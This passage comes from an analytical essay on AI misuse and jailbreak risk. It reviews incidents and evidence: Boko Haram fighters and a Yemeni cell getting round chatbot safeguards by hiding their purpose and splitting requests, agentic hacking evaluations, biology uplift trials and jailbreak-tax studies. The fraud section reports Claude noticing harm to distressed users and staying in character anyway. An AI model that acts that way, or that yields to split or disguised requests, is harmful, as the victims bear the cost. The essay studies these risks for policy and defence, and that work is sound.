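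The number of people hurt as a result is much harder to determine. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's conclusion that AI had aided attack planning and bomb design because "users have successfully circumvented some safeguards". But an experienced armed group also has other ways to learn these things. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, which draws on an AFP interview with Juelich, mentions the internet and both foreign and homegrown expertise. The harm depends greatly on whether the chatbots made competent bomb-makers slightly better or gave new recruits skills they would otherwise have lacked.

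The former fighters may also have misremembered or exaggerated, and their accounts cover only the models available before they left. Press coverage adds little independent support, because all of it relies on the same 27 people. Still, they described their own crimes to a researcher in detail, and their methods match what testers and companies have reported elsewhere. It is reasonable to believe that Boko Haram bypassed safeguards and used the answers, but it is unclear how much the answers mattered.

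Anthropic reports that a cell in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of human engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the cell hid the purpose of the work and spread it over many sessions, and some requests got through. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon, but by the time the company banned the cell's accounts, it had already built simulation software that worked without Claude.

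A freelance team in Russia used Claude to write control software for a swarm of explosive drones. They designed it so that a small AI model on each drone could pick targets, including people, and detonate the drone without a human decision. The team tested the system in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards. Anthropic does not describe any attack that used the system.

At the other extreme, one attacker used AI, but it made little difference. The German broadcaster DW reports that a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates in May 2025. A knife attack takes no expertise, and safeguards against weapons would not necessarily catch an essay.

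### Fraud that looks like ordinary use

Fraud has reached more people than most of these cases, often without anyone bypassing a refusal. A studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play invented people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, or nearly 100 per person. Users had to pay to keep chatting. To make the apps seem genuine, the studio hired real people for video calls and mixed them in with the personas, about one for every three.

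The operation triggered no refusals because each conversation looked like ordinary role-play. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including when users mentioned serious illness or distress. Anthropic does not say how much money users lost.

North Korean workers made even more ordinary requests. In 2025, Anthropic found that they were using Claude to get remote jobs at technology companies and then to do the work. The wages were intended for the country's weapons programmes. Some of the workers seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without Claude. About 61% of their activity was building the visible parts of websites and apps. Blocking such requests would also block a large share of Claude's paying customers, so only account checks and investigations could catch this kind of misuse.

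### Whether any case reached the threshold

None of these incidents is known to have killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage. A few are hard to classify, however, and one attack that never happened might have been much worse.

The cost of the ShinyHunters thefts is hard to estimate. At one airline, the attackers got into systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. If there were 50 million records, a loss of $20 per record would total $1 billion. Anthropic does not report that the attackers took those records, and it gives no figure for any losses, so there is no reason to put the damage that high, though no published figure rules it out.

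The definition would count some attacks in which a model made no difference. Boko Haram killed more than 50 people in single attacks years before ChatGPT existed. If one of its fighters had asked ChatGPT a minor question while planning a similar attack in 2024, that attack would count as a deliberate act "aided by a model". No such case is known. To test the worst-case argument fairly, a catastrophe should count only if it would have been much less likely or much smaller without the model.

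According to the OECD's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026), a criminal group used AI to find a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers, in a widely used administration tool and to write code that exploited it. The group planned a mass attack, but Google's threat researchers stopped it before it happened. The damage could have ranged from minor to disastrous, depending on how many systems the group reached before someone noticed.

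Some serious harm would never meet the threshold, because it does not consist of deaths, injuries or financial loss in one event. Anthropic describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. At the operator's request, the system was changed to produce a file on a person from their phone number without requiring a warrant. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the finished system runs on local AI models, so the ban did not affect it. This record also excludes break-ins by models during their developers' own tests, because no user was trying to cause harm.

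### What the record misses

These cases are known only because somebody noticed them and chose to publish. As interest in AI-assisted crime grows, security firms look harder for it and journalists write more about it, so the number of reported attacks would rise even if the number of attacks did not. A rise from 27 to 177 in two years is probably too steep for attention alone to explain, but there is no good way to separate the effect of attention from a real increase in attacks. The count also misses attacks on companies that quietly pay a ransom or never discover the breach.

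Investigators can wrongly attribute an attack to AI or miss its involvement. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) describes a hacker who used Claude to steal sensitive data from the Mexican government, and notes that the authorities denied it. The entry counts the theft as real harm based on a report and expert analysis. In the zero-day case, part of the evidence for AI involvement was the style of the code, including explanatory comments like those language models tend to write. Such evidence can mislead, because an attacker can delete these comments and a human programmer may write similar ones.

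Much of the detail comes from Anthropic's investigations of its own product. The company can see conversations that outsiders can't, but only those on Claude. It also chose the cases in its September report for being the "most notable and novel" it had found, so they are not typical misuse. Its incentives are mixed, because reports of sophisticated attackers make its models look powerful and its investigators look alert, while a report of serious damage would invite lawsuits and regulation.

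Other developers may have less misuse to report because they look for it less. An AI Frontiers article cites legal scholars who warn that companies could be deterred from documenting their models' risks by the fear that such records would help someone sue them. Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the article, emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated reply. A company that does not follow up on such warnings is unlikely to report in detail who has misused its models.

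The largest gap in the record is misuse of open-weight models, whose use no company can monitor. Such misuse comes to light only if the attacker makes a mistake or the victim finds traces. Of the 289 attacks on Miessler's list, 170 have no named model, and some of those attackers may well have used open-weight models.

These gaps matter less for a catastrophe than for everyday crime. A mass killing or a billion-dollar cyberattack would be hard to miss, although investigators could still miss AI's role in it. Malbear Labs learned what the agent in Operation Snowball had done because the attacker left more than 70 transcripts in an unprotected folder on the internet.

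## The case that breakable models have proved less dangerous than feared

The optimists treat the worst-case argument as a prediction and compare it with what happened:

1. Until late 2025, testers could jailbreak every leading model they tried, and many of the methods were public.
2. A great many people could therefore have used a jailbroken model.
3. If being breakable made a model as dangerous as worst-case reasoning implies, some of those people would have caused a catastrophe.
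4. Nobody is known to have done so.
5. So the step from "this model can be broken" to "this model will cause a catastrophe" is weak.

Even if this conclusion is correct, a catastrophe could still happen and safeguards could still be worth having. But the conclusion implies that something other than safeguards has kept people safe. The argument is incomplete without a convincing account of what that is, because the absence of major harm so far could otherwise be luck.

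### From a jailbreak to a catastrophe

A jailbroken model can contribute to a catastrophe only if several conditions hold. Someone must want to cause one, get past the safeguards, and receive help good enough to make up for what they can't do themselves. They must also manage everything outside the model, such as getting materials, handling them and delivering the weapon. And they must do all of this without being stopped.

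Suppose that 100 people a year want to cause a catastrophe and turn to a model for help. Jailbreaks always work, so all 100 get past the safeguards. The help is good enough for 20% of them, 1% of those manage the steps outside the model, and the authorities fail to stop half of the rest. All these numbers are invented. The expected number of catastrophes a year is:

100 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.1

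That is one every ten years, even though every attacker beat the safeguards. Universal jailbreaks raise the chance of beating the safeguards to 1, but the other factors can still keep the total low.

By the same arithmetic, safeguards that stopped nine attackers in ten would cut the total to one catastrophe a century. A jailbreak that defeats those safeguards can therefore make a catastrophe ten times as likely, though it is not enough to cause one by itself.

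### How many people could have used the jailbreaks

The first two premises are easy to overstate. Some universal jailbreaks that testers found were never public. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it has since addressed the problem. The public has very little opportunity to exploit a flaw that only a few specialists know about for a short time.

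Attackers rarely needed anything as sophisticated as the universal jailbreaks that testers found. A false cover story was often enough, and anyone could use open-weight models. So the second premise is true, but mostly for reasons other than universal jailbreaks.

Some dangerous users may not need to bypass any safeguards. In *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, Sørensen points out that a trained scientist can ask a long series of ordinary questions about proteins or purification without mentioning a weapon. Thousands of legitimate researchers ask the same questions every day. For such a person, the second factor in the chain is close to 1 however good the safeguards are, unless the developer blocks many questions about normal biology.

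### Few people want a catastrophe

David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, thinks people should start by asking why there is so little terrorism. His answer, in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), is that most people don't want to commit it, and the few who do rarely have the expertise and resources to make a biological weapon.

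The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in biological and biomedical sciences, according to the same article. Yet the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history is still the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Many thousands of people have acquired relevant skills since then without using them to kill anyone.

Most terrorists also have reasons to avoid exotic weapons. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, describes terrorist groups as conservative organisations for which a failed experiment can be fatal. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. A disease might also kill a group's own supporters. Byman and Subrahmanian expect the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with less skilled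 attackers becoming modestly more competent.

Indian investigators allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket bomb. Even if the allegation is true, it is hard to say how much ChatGPT added to what the suspect could have learned from YouTube.

Terrorists' preference for simple weapons explains much of the record, because a catastrophe is defined here as only at least 50 deaths or serious injuries. An attacker can kill that many people with a truck or a rifle and has little need for a chatbot.

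The exceptions are people who want destruction for its own sake. Byman and Subrahmanian consider cults and nihilistic individuals the bigger danger, since they have no supporters to lose. It matters a great deal how many such people there are, but nobody knows. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Transformer quotes, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei worries that there may be "a large number of such people" who lack only an easy method, but neither he nor Manheim gives a count.

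Luca Righetti attempts one in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a report published by the research organisation GovAI. It covers individuals or groups of up to five people who make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. Righetti combined case studies, interviews and a survey of experts and forecasters to estimate each step. The table gives his estimates first without advanced AI help, then with a future AI that coaches people through laboratory work and attack planning. The last row is the product of the three rows above it.

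| | Laboratory biology PhDs | People with science or engineering degrees | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Capable attackers a year, before anyone stops them | 0.009 → 0.018 | 0.006 → 0.132 | 0.002 → 0.040 |

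Without the AI coach, these estimates imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, but only about one every 60 years by someone with the necessary laboratory skill. Some of those people would be caught, and Righetti gives a released virus about a 20% chance of causing an epidemic. He puts the overall probability of an epidemic at 0.15% a year.

The table's weakest numbers are its estimates of the share of people who would try. Righetti rates the evidence for them as low and notes that security agencies may hold private data. His 90% range for the annual probability of an epidemic runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of 70. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave a similar figure, 0.1%, but they also relied on judgment.

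Would-be attackers' lack of persistence also limits the harm. Righetti estimates that of those who put in a month of work, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. Most would still give up on a difficult project if AI made it only somewhat easier.

### The work a chatbot cannot do

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-known case that the important barriers to misuse lie outside the model. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that information about making pathogens is already easy to find online, and that the hard parts are obtaining the materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting yourself, and spreading the pathogen. A model might help with those steps too, but mainly by answering general questions about biology, so it would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain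 of never helping a bioterrorist.

Their simplest example is a phishing email, which tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, while the harm is in the linked page, which the model never sees. A model that refused to write such emails would have to refuse ordinary business emails too.

Narayanan and Kapoor developed the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect that attempts to make models refuse misuse will remain brittle, so they want the main defences placed where attackers use a model's output. These defences include email filters and browser protections against phishing, and controls on buying materials and screening of synthetic DNA orders to guard against biological weapons.

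Narayanan and Kapoor assume that people will misuse models and ask what would limit the damage. They wrote the first essay in March 2024, before most of the recorded attacks, so the later record is a fair test of it. The essay has held up well on one point, because many of the attackers Anthropic caught had split their work into requests that looked harmless.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to *AI safety is not a model property*, accepts several of that paper's points but objects to ruling out any one place to intervene. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also want models to refuse some requests, such as for sexual images of children, and think refusals can slow casual attackers.

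Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* by looking at the whole process of a biological attack, from an intention and an idea through genetic data, a live organism and testing to release. They found that published studies of chatbots covered mainly the early stage of gathering information and planning, and concluded on that evidence that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. They also cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials.

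That number may be too reassuring. Righetti's table also implies that about 30,000 biology PhDs could make the virus, but it adds roughly 200,000 people with a science or engineering degree and another 200,000 or so without one. The difference depends on how much skill the laboratory work takes, which experts dispute.

The strongest evidence for the practical barriers is historical. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money, laboratories and trained scientists, attempted at least six biological attacks between 1990 and 1995. According to Sørensen, all failed because the cult grew the wrong strains and never worked out how to spread what it had. At its peak, Islamic State spent more than $10 million a year on chemical and biological weapons. It carried out dozens of chemical attacks but is not known to have had a usable biological weapon.

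Sørensen was writing about Denmark's official assessment of biological threats, published in June 2026, which found that AI gives limited help to people without professional training. But the two chatbot studies that Sørensen says it cites date from 2023 and 2024, so they cannot show how much the models of 2026 would help a novice. The assessment also found that AI gives competent scientists a significant advantage, especially in developing new weapons. This is less reassuring, because the optimists' argument depends on attackers lacking laboratory skill, which these scientists have.

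Chemical weapons are also less reassuring. After its biological failures, Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50. Members had planned to spray it as a fine mist but instead punctured plastic bags of it with umbrella tips. If a model had helped, even this botched attack would have been large enough to count as a catastrophe. Manheim notes that the cult hadn't worked out where or how to release the sarin, and Transformer suggests that today's AI might have helped with such planning.

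The outside defences are also weaker than the argument needs. In a study published in 2018, Canadian researchers rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail for about $100,000. Transformer reported early in 2026 that no American rule required companies to screen such orders. Governments therefore still have to put in place the screening that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

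A cyberattack needs no laboratory. The attacker in Operation Snowball chose a target and left an AI agent to do most of the work inside the victim's network. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that AI could tip the balance towards attackers, as the first internet worms did, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They propose finding and fixing weaknesses faster, as the software industry did after the worms, because they think restricting the best models would gain a few months at most.

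In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), Eric Rescorla agrees that developers cannot practically stop skilled people from misusing models and that defenders should concentrate on the consequences. But Rescorla is more pessimistic about cybersecurity, and thinks attackers already have the advantage and may keep it for some time.

Motive may partly explain why no AI-assisted cyberattack is known to have done $1 billion of damage, if physical obstacles don't. The extortionists in Anthropic's reports wanted victims who could pay, and the spies wanted to keep their access. Neither group gains much from wrecking an economy. That protection would disappear if a hostile government or a nihilist wanted to wreck one.

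### What people predicted for the models of 2023 to 2025

Most of the warnings that gave a date predicted that models would become able to help cause a catastrophe. The third premise, however, rests on the assumption that worst-case reasoning predicted an actual catastrophe by now.

In July 2023, TechRound reports, Amodei warned that AI systems could help create biological weapons in two to three years, or between mid-2025 and mid-2026. In December 2025, according to Transformer, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. If OpenAI was right, Amodei's timing was roughly right too. An absence of attacks in 2024 would not be evidence against his warning, because he had not predicted any.

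A 2023 study that Peppin and colleagues discuss comes closer to a failed prediction. Small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that chatbots would put pandemic-capable pathogens within reach of many people, including some with little laboratory experience. They did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary internet search, so they could not show that the models had added anything. Their prediction is hard to refute because they gave no date, but nothing in the record up to 2025 suggests that it had come true.

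Those who played down the risk also limited their claims to the time of writing. In January 2024, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology said that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon "at this time". Peppin and colleagues limited their conclusion to current models when their review first appeared in December 2024. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, OpenAI had reversed its earlier assessment by April 2025 and concluded that its models were approaching high risk. The reassurances and the later warnings may both have been right about the models they described.

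Even in Righetti's scenario with an AI coach, the probability of an epidemic rises only to about 1% a year, which would leave a 97% chance of three years without one. The scenario would still add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, because an epidemic, though rare, could kill millions. Someone who accepts these figures could therefore consider the risk unacceptable without being surprised by the record so far.

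Experts on terrorism have overestimated such dangers before. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. No nuclear or large biological attack followed. That is a reason to be wary of alarming forecasts, though one event failing to happen is weak evidence against a forecast that gave it a 50% chance.

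The third premise is therefore strongest against the general form of the worst-case argument, which doesn't say when catastrophe would come or distinguish weak models from strong ones. If any exploitable flaw in any widely used model were enough to make catastrophe likely, the models of 2023 to 2025 should have caused a catastrophe. The record is much weaker evidence against the claim that the danger would come with later models.

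### When a better model changes several factors at once

The invented example treated each factor as a fixed number. But a more capable model could give sufficient help to every attacker instead of 20%, and by coaching them through purchases, laboratory work and delivery, it could raise the share who manage the outside steps from 1% to 10%. With everything else unchanged, the calculation becomes:

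100 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5

Catastrophes have increased from one a decade to five a year, although jailbreaks are no easier than before. The optimists' explanation can be entirely correct about the past and still be falsely reassuring, because some of the factors that kept the total low depend on the model.

The invented increase is fiftyfold, much larger than in Righetti's model, where the annual probability of an epidemic rises about sevenfold. But his estimates show the same mechanism. The AI coach helps people make the virus and plan the operation, and Righetti also assumes that twice as many non-experts would try. In his table, the number of capable attackers rises from about 0.017 a year to 0.19, and the share who are PhDs falls from about half to less than a tenth. Manheim observes that motive and skill rarely coincide. This is a strong protection today, but an AI able to supply the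 skill would weaken it more than any other protection.

The experts Righetti interviewed compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Removing one barrier may not matter much if the others are sound, but removing several multiplies the risk. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) argues that AI is already shortening work that once took years of expertise and costly laboratories. The Danish assessment concludes that the risk depends increasingly on people's intentions and less on technology or access.

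Sørensen adds that AI might be able to do the work of a whole research team. Police and intelligence services can disrupt a team by watching its purchases or catching its members. A single person working with an AI would give them less to find, and so would also be less likely to be stopped. She calls this conjecture and reports the Danish view that current models are not close to replacing a research team.

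Byman and Subrahmanian point out that many attacks fail because the people involved are frightened, inexperienced or careless, and they doubt that AI can eliminate those weaknesses. Defenders can use AI too, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to improve the screening of DNA orders and help companies find flaws in their software before attackers do.

How far that could offset the added danger from a more capable model depends on how much defenders improve. In the second calculation, ten attackers a year would cause a catastrophe if the authorities didn't stop them, and the authorities stop half. To bring the total back to one catastrophe a decade, they would have to stop 99%.

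## The reply that earlier models were too weak to do great harm

The pessimists accept that nobody has used a jailbroken model to cause a catastrophe, but they deny that this is evidence about jailbreaks. If someone breaks the lock on an empty room and nothing goes missing, nobody has learned whether locks matter. On this view, an attacker who got past the safeguards of a 2023 model found very little that could turn a failed plot into a successful one. The reply goes like this:

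1. A jailbreak can lead to a catastrophe only if the unlocked model supplies something the attacker needs and lacks.
2. Until recently, no model could supply enough of it.
3. So until recently there would have been no catastrophe, however dangerous it is to jailbreak a capable model.
4. An outcome that would have happened either way is not evidence for either side.
5. So the record counts only from the time when a breakable model could supply what an attacker lacked.

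The logic is sound, so the reply depends mainly on its second premise, which researchers can test.

Anyone who gives this reply also concedes that the worst-case argument was wrong about the earlier models, since they had flaws that anyone could exploit and still weren't dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. People who said in 2023 that jailbreaks already made chatbots too dangerous to trust can't use the reply without admitting a mistake. Even if the reply is correct, it shows only that the early record is uninformative, and doesn't establish whether later models are dangerous.

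Criminals got useful work out of Claude in 2025, so the claim that earlier models were too weak has to mean that they could not yet give the kind of help a catastrophe requires. The help required depends on the attacker. A novice who wants to make a virus lacks laboratory skill, while a trained virologist may lack only time, so there is no single date when models stopped being too weak.

### When developers stopped relying on weakness

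Until the spring of 2025, the leading developers argued that their models were safe because the models lacked dangerous capabilities. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes how that changed within a few months, beginning with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in May, followed by OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in July, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 in August. By then, all four companies said their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and that safeguards would keep extremists from using those capabilities.

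That date is when developers could no longer rule out the danger, but the danger may not have arrived then. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that to rule it out, companies used to cite biology tests on which models did worse than experts. They could no longer do so after early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a model can do well on such questions without being much use to a beginner in the lab. Transformer reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the company was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift".

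Models could also have been dangerous before the warnings began. AI Lab Watch complains that the companies' test results never properly supported their claims that earlier models were too weak to do great harm.

### What AI added at the laboratory bench

Most early studies of uplift in biology tested planning on paper. The 2023 exercise with students had no comparison group, but later studies did. AISI asked people without scientific training to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have succeeded.

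Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found an effect of similar size with 57 novices and eight sets of computer-based problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with an expert comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, which may account for some of the difference. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards. The models often did better alone than the novices using them, so a more skilful user could presumably have got better results from them.

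Neither study measured whether a novice could do the work by hand. The few public experiments that did were all short or had ten participants or fewer, until the non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It gave 77 internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 internet access without AI. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial came close to measuring what a jailbroken model could add. In 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped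 laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. About 69% of the AI group grew cells, against 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers when participants asked which DNA sequences and chemicals to use, and a beginner is unlikely to spot such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

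The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, because far fewer people finished than the organisers expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

A very large benefit is harder to reconcile with the data. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had separately estimated that a future AI coach would make science and engineering graduates 11 times as likely to be able to make a virus. The trial's pooled estimate for completing the three central tasks is a 1.3-fold increase, with an upper limit of about 2.4. The participants and tasks differed from those in Righetti's scenario, but the models of mid-2025 appear to have helped much less than the coach he envisaged.

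Optimists can say this result shows that laboratory work is a real barrier, and pessimists can say it shows that the models were too weak to get people past it. Both are saying that chatbots could not teach most novices the practical skills they lacked. They disagree about whether later models will be able to.

The trial can't settle that, because it tested only the models of one summer. METR, which worked on the trial, notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running, and proposes a new trial about every six months. There are also hints that the result was incomplete even for 2025. AISI reports that novices in its unpublished studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But AISI gives no success rates, and Hong and colleagues found no such link in the one task where they looked for it.

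Models may help trained scientists more than they help novices. According to Transformer, in exercises by Google and Anthropic, models sped up experts' research but often confused novices, partly by flattering them and leaving out detail. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about skilled attackers than about novices. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run, because recruiting the teams and defining success in new research are difficult.

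In biology, the pessimists' second premise holds up well for novices until at least August 2025. Public evidence does not show that models have since become able to get a novice through the laboratory work. For trained scientists, the date when the premise stopped holding is mostly guesswork, and it could be earlier than the developers' warnings.

### How soon models could break into a network alone

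It is easier to tell when models became able to hack, because evaluators can give a model the whole task and see whether it succeeds. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks. By late 2025, the best models completed about half of them, and AISI had tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task. But models still struggled with attacks that had several stages. AISI reported results for the first three stages of a simulated network with nine, and success rates were low on the second and third.

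In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole of The Last Ones, a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model completed it in three of ten attempts. It also completed 73% of the expert-level tasks. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone had given it access.

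Anthropic does not offer Mythos to the general public, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level, with a 71.4% success rate on the expert-level tasks, according to The Decoder. AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards with six hours of expert work, so by spring 2026 at least one model could be jailbroken and was able to do serious hacking. A newer version of Mythos then beat every simulated network AISI had at the time, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

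AISI built a much harder network, Zero Energy, with advice from the British government's National Cyber Security Centre, and expected it to remain difficult for some time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the network in every run they completed.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Defences | Weak | Many standard security practices |
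| Deliberate weak route for the model to find | Yes | No |
| Security staff responding to the attack | No | No |
| Results | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and it had come out only in July. Both Astra models treated the network as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier networks.

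AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This is an advantage here, because the pessimists' reply is about what the models could do for an attacker who had already got past the safeguards. It would be a serious limitation if the aim were to measure risk to the public.

Other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started with the foothold an attacker would first have to gain. The network had automated defences but nobody was watching it, so the test can't show whether the models would have avoided detection or done lasting damage. The network was also smaller than most company networks, so it had fewer places to get lost but also fewer ways in. AISI calls the results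 "a floor, not a ceiling".

Tests on real software also show a sharp but less complete improvement. Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

For an attacker with no hacking skill, the date when models are capable enough is therefore about April 2026 for small, poorly defended networks and late 2026 for better-defended ones. That leaves at most about eight months of effective exposure. But plenty of attackers have some skill and don't need a model that can do everything. The espionage group that Anthropic caught in September 2025 left most of the tactical work to Claude. The reply that models were too weak is least convincing for groups like that one, which already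 had useful help from a model in 2025.

### Whether a broken model is a weaker model

Dating a model's capability this way assumes that a jailbreak doesn't reduce that capability. If jailbreaking made a model much worse, an attacker would have to wait for a stronger one. Early research did find that jailbreaks made models less capable, an effect called the jailbreak tax. It occurs because complicated jailbreaks give a model extra work, such as decoding a disguised request.

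Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured how much capability more recent models lose when jailbroken. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked the company's real safeguards. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five science tests, mostly in biology, with and without each jailbreak. These questions stood in for dangerous ones.

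Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. A model that normally got 60% of the questions right would have got about 40%. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. Scores fell less on simple recall than on hard reasoning.

Jailbreaks by the best attackers also weaken a model less than the average jailbreak does. The most effective jailbreak in the study lowered Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%, and it got 92–100% of a set of harmful biology requests past the classifiers on three Claude models. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to assume that jailbreaks will make a model less capable when arguing that it is safe. AISI's own jailbreaks had also reduced models' accuracy only slightly.

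Long agentic tasks may be an exception. In a preliminary experiment in the study, a selection of the jailbreaks cut Opus 4.6's performance on one such task by 40% on average. Hacking is agentic work, so a jailbroken model might do noticeably worse on Zero Energy than AISI's unrestricted models. The study also found that longer jailbreaks tended to reduce performance more. But the agent in Operation Snowball worked its way through the victims' networks despite its very long jailbreak prompt.

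On balance, these results support the pessimists. Jailbreaking made the weaker models even less capable, which is another reason to expect little harm from them. The strongest models lose much less capability when jailbroken.

### Ten hours of work against a year of it

Some critics in online forums argue that having to find a jailbreak is a trivial obstacle to anyone serious about building a weapon. If an expert can break any model in about ten hours, and the weapon takes a year of full-time work, or roughly 2,000 hours, the safeguards add half a percent to the work. A group with its own expert wouldn't need a universal jailbreak either, because the expert could find a new one whenever the group got stuck.

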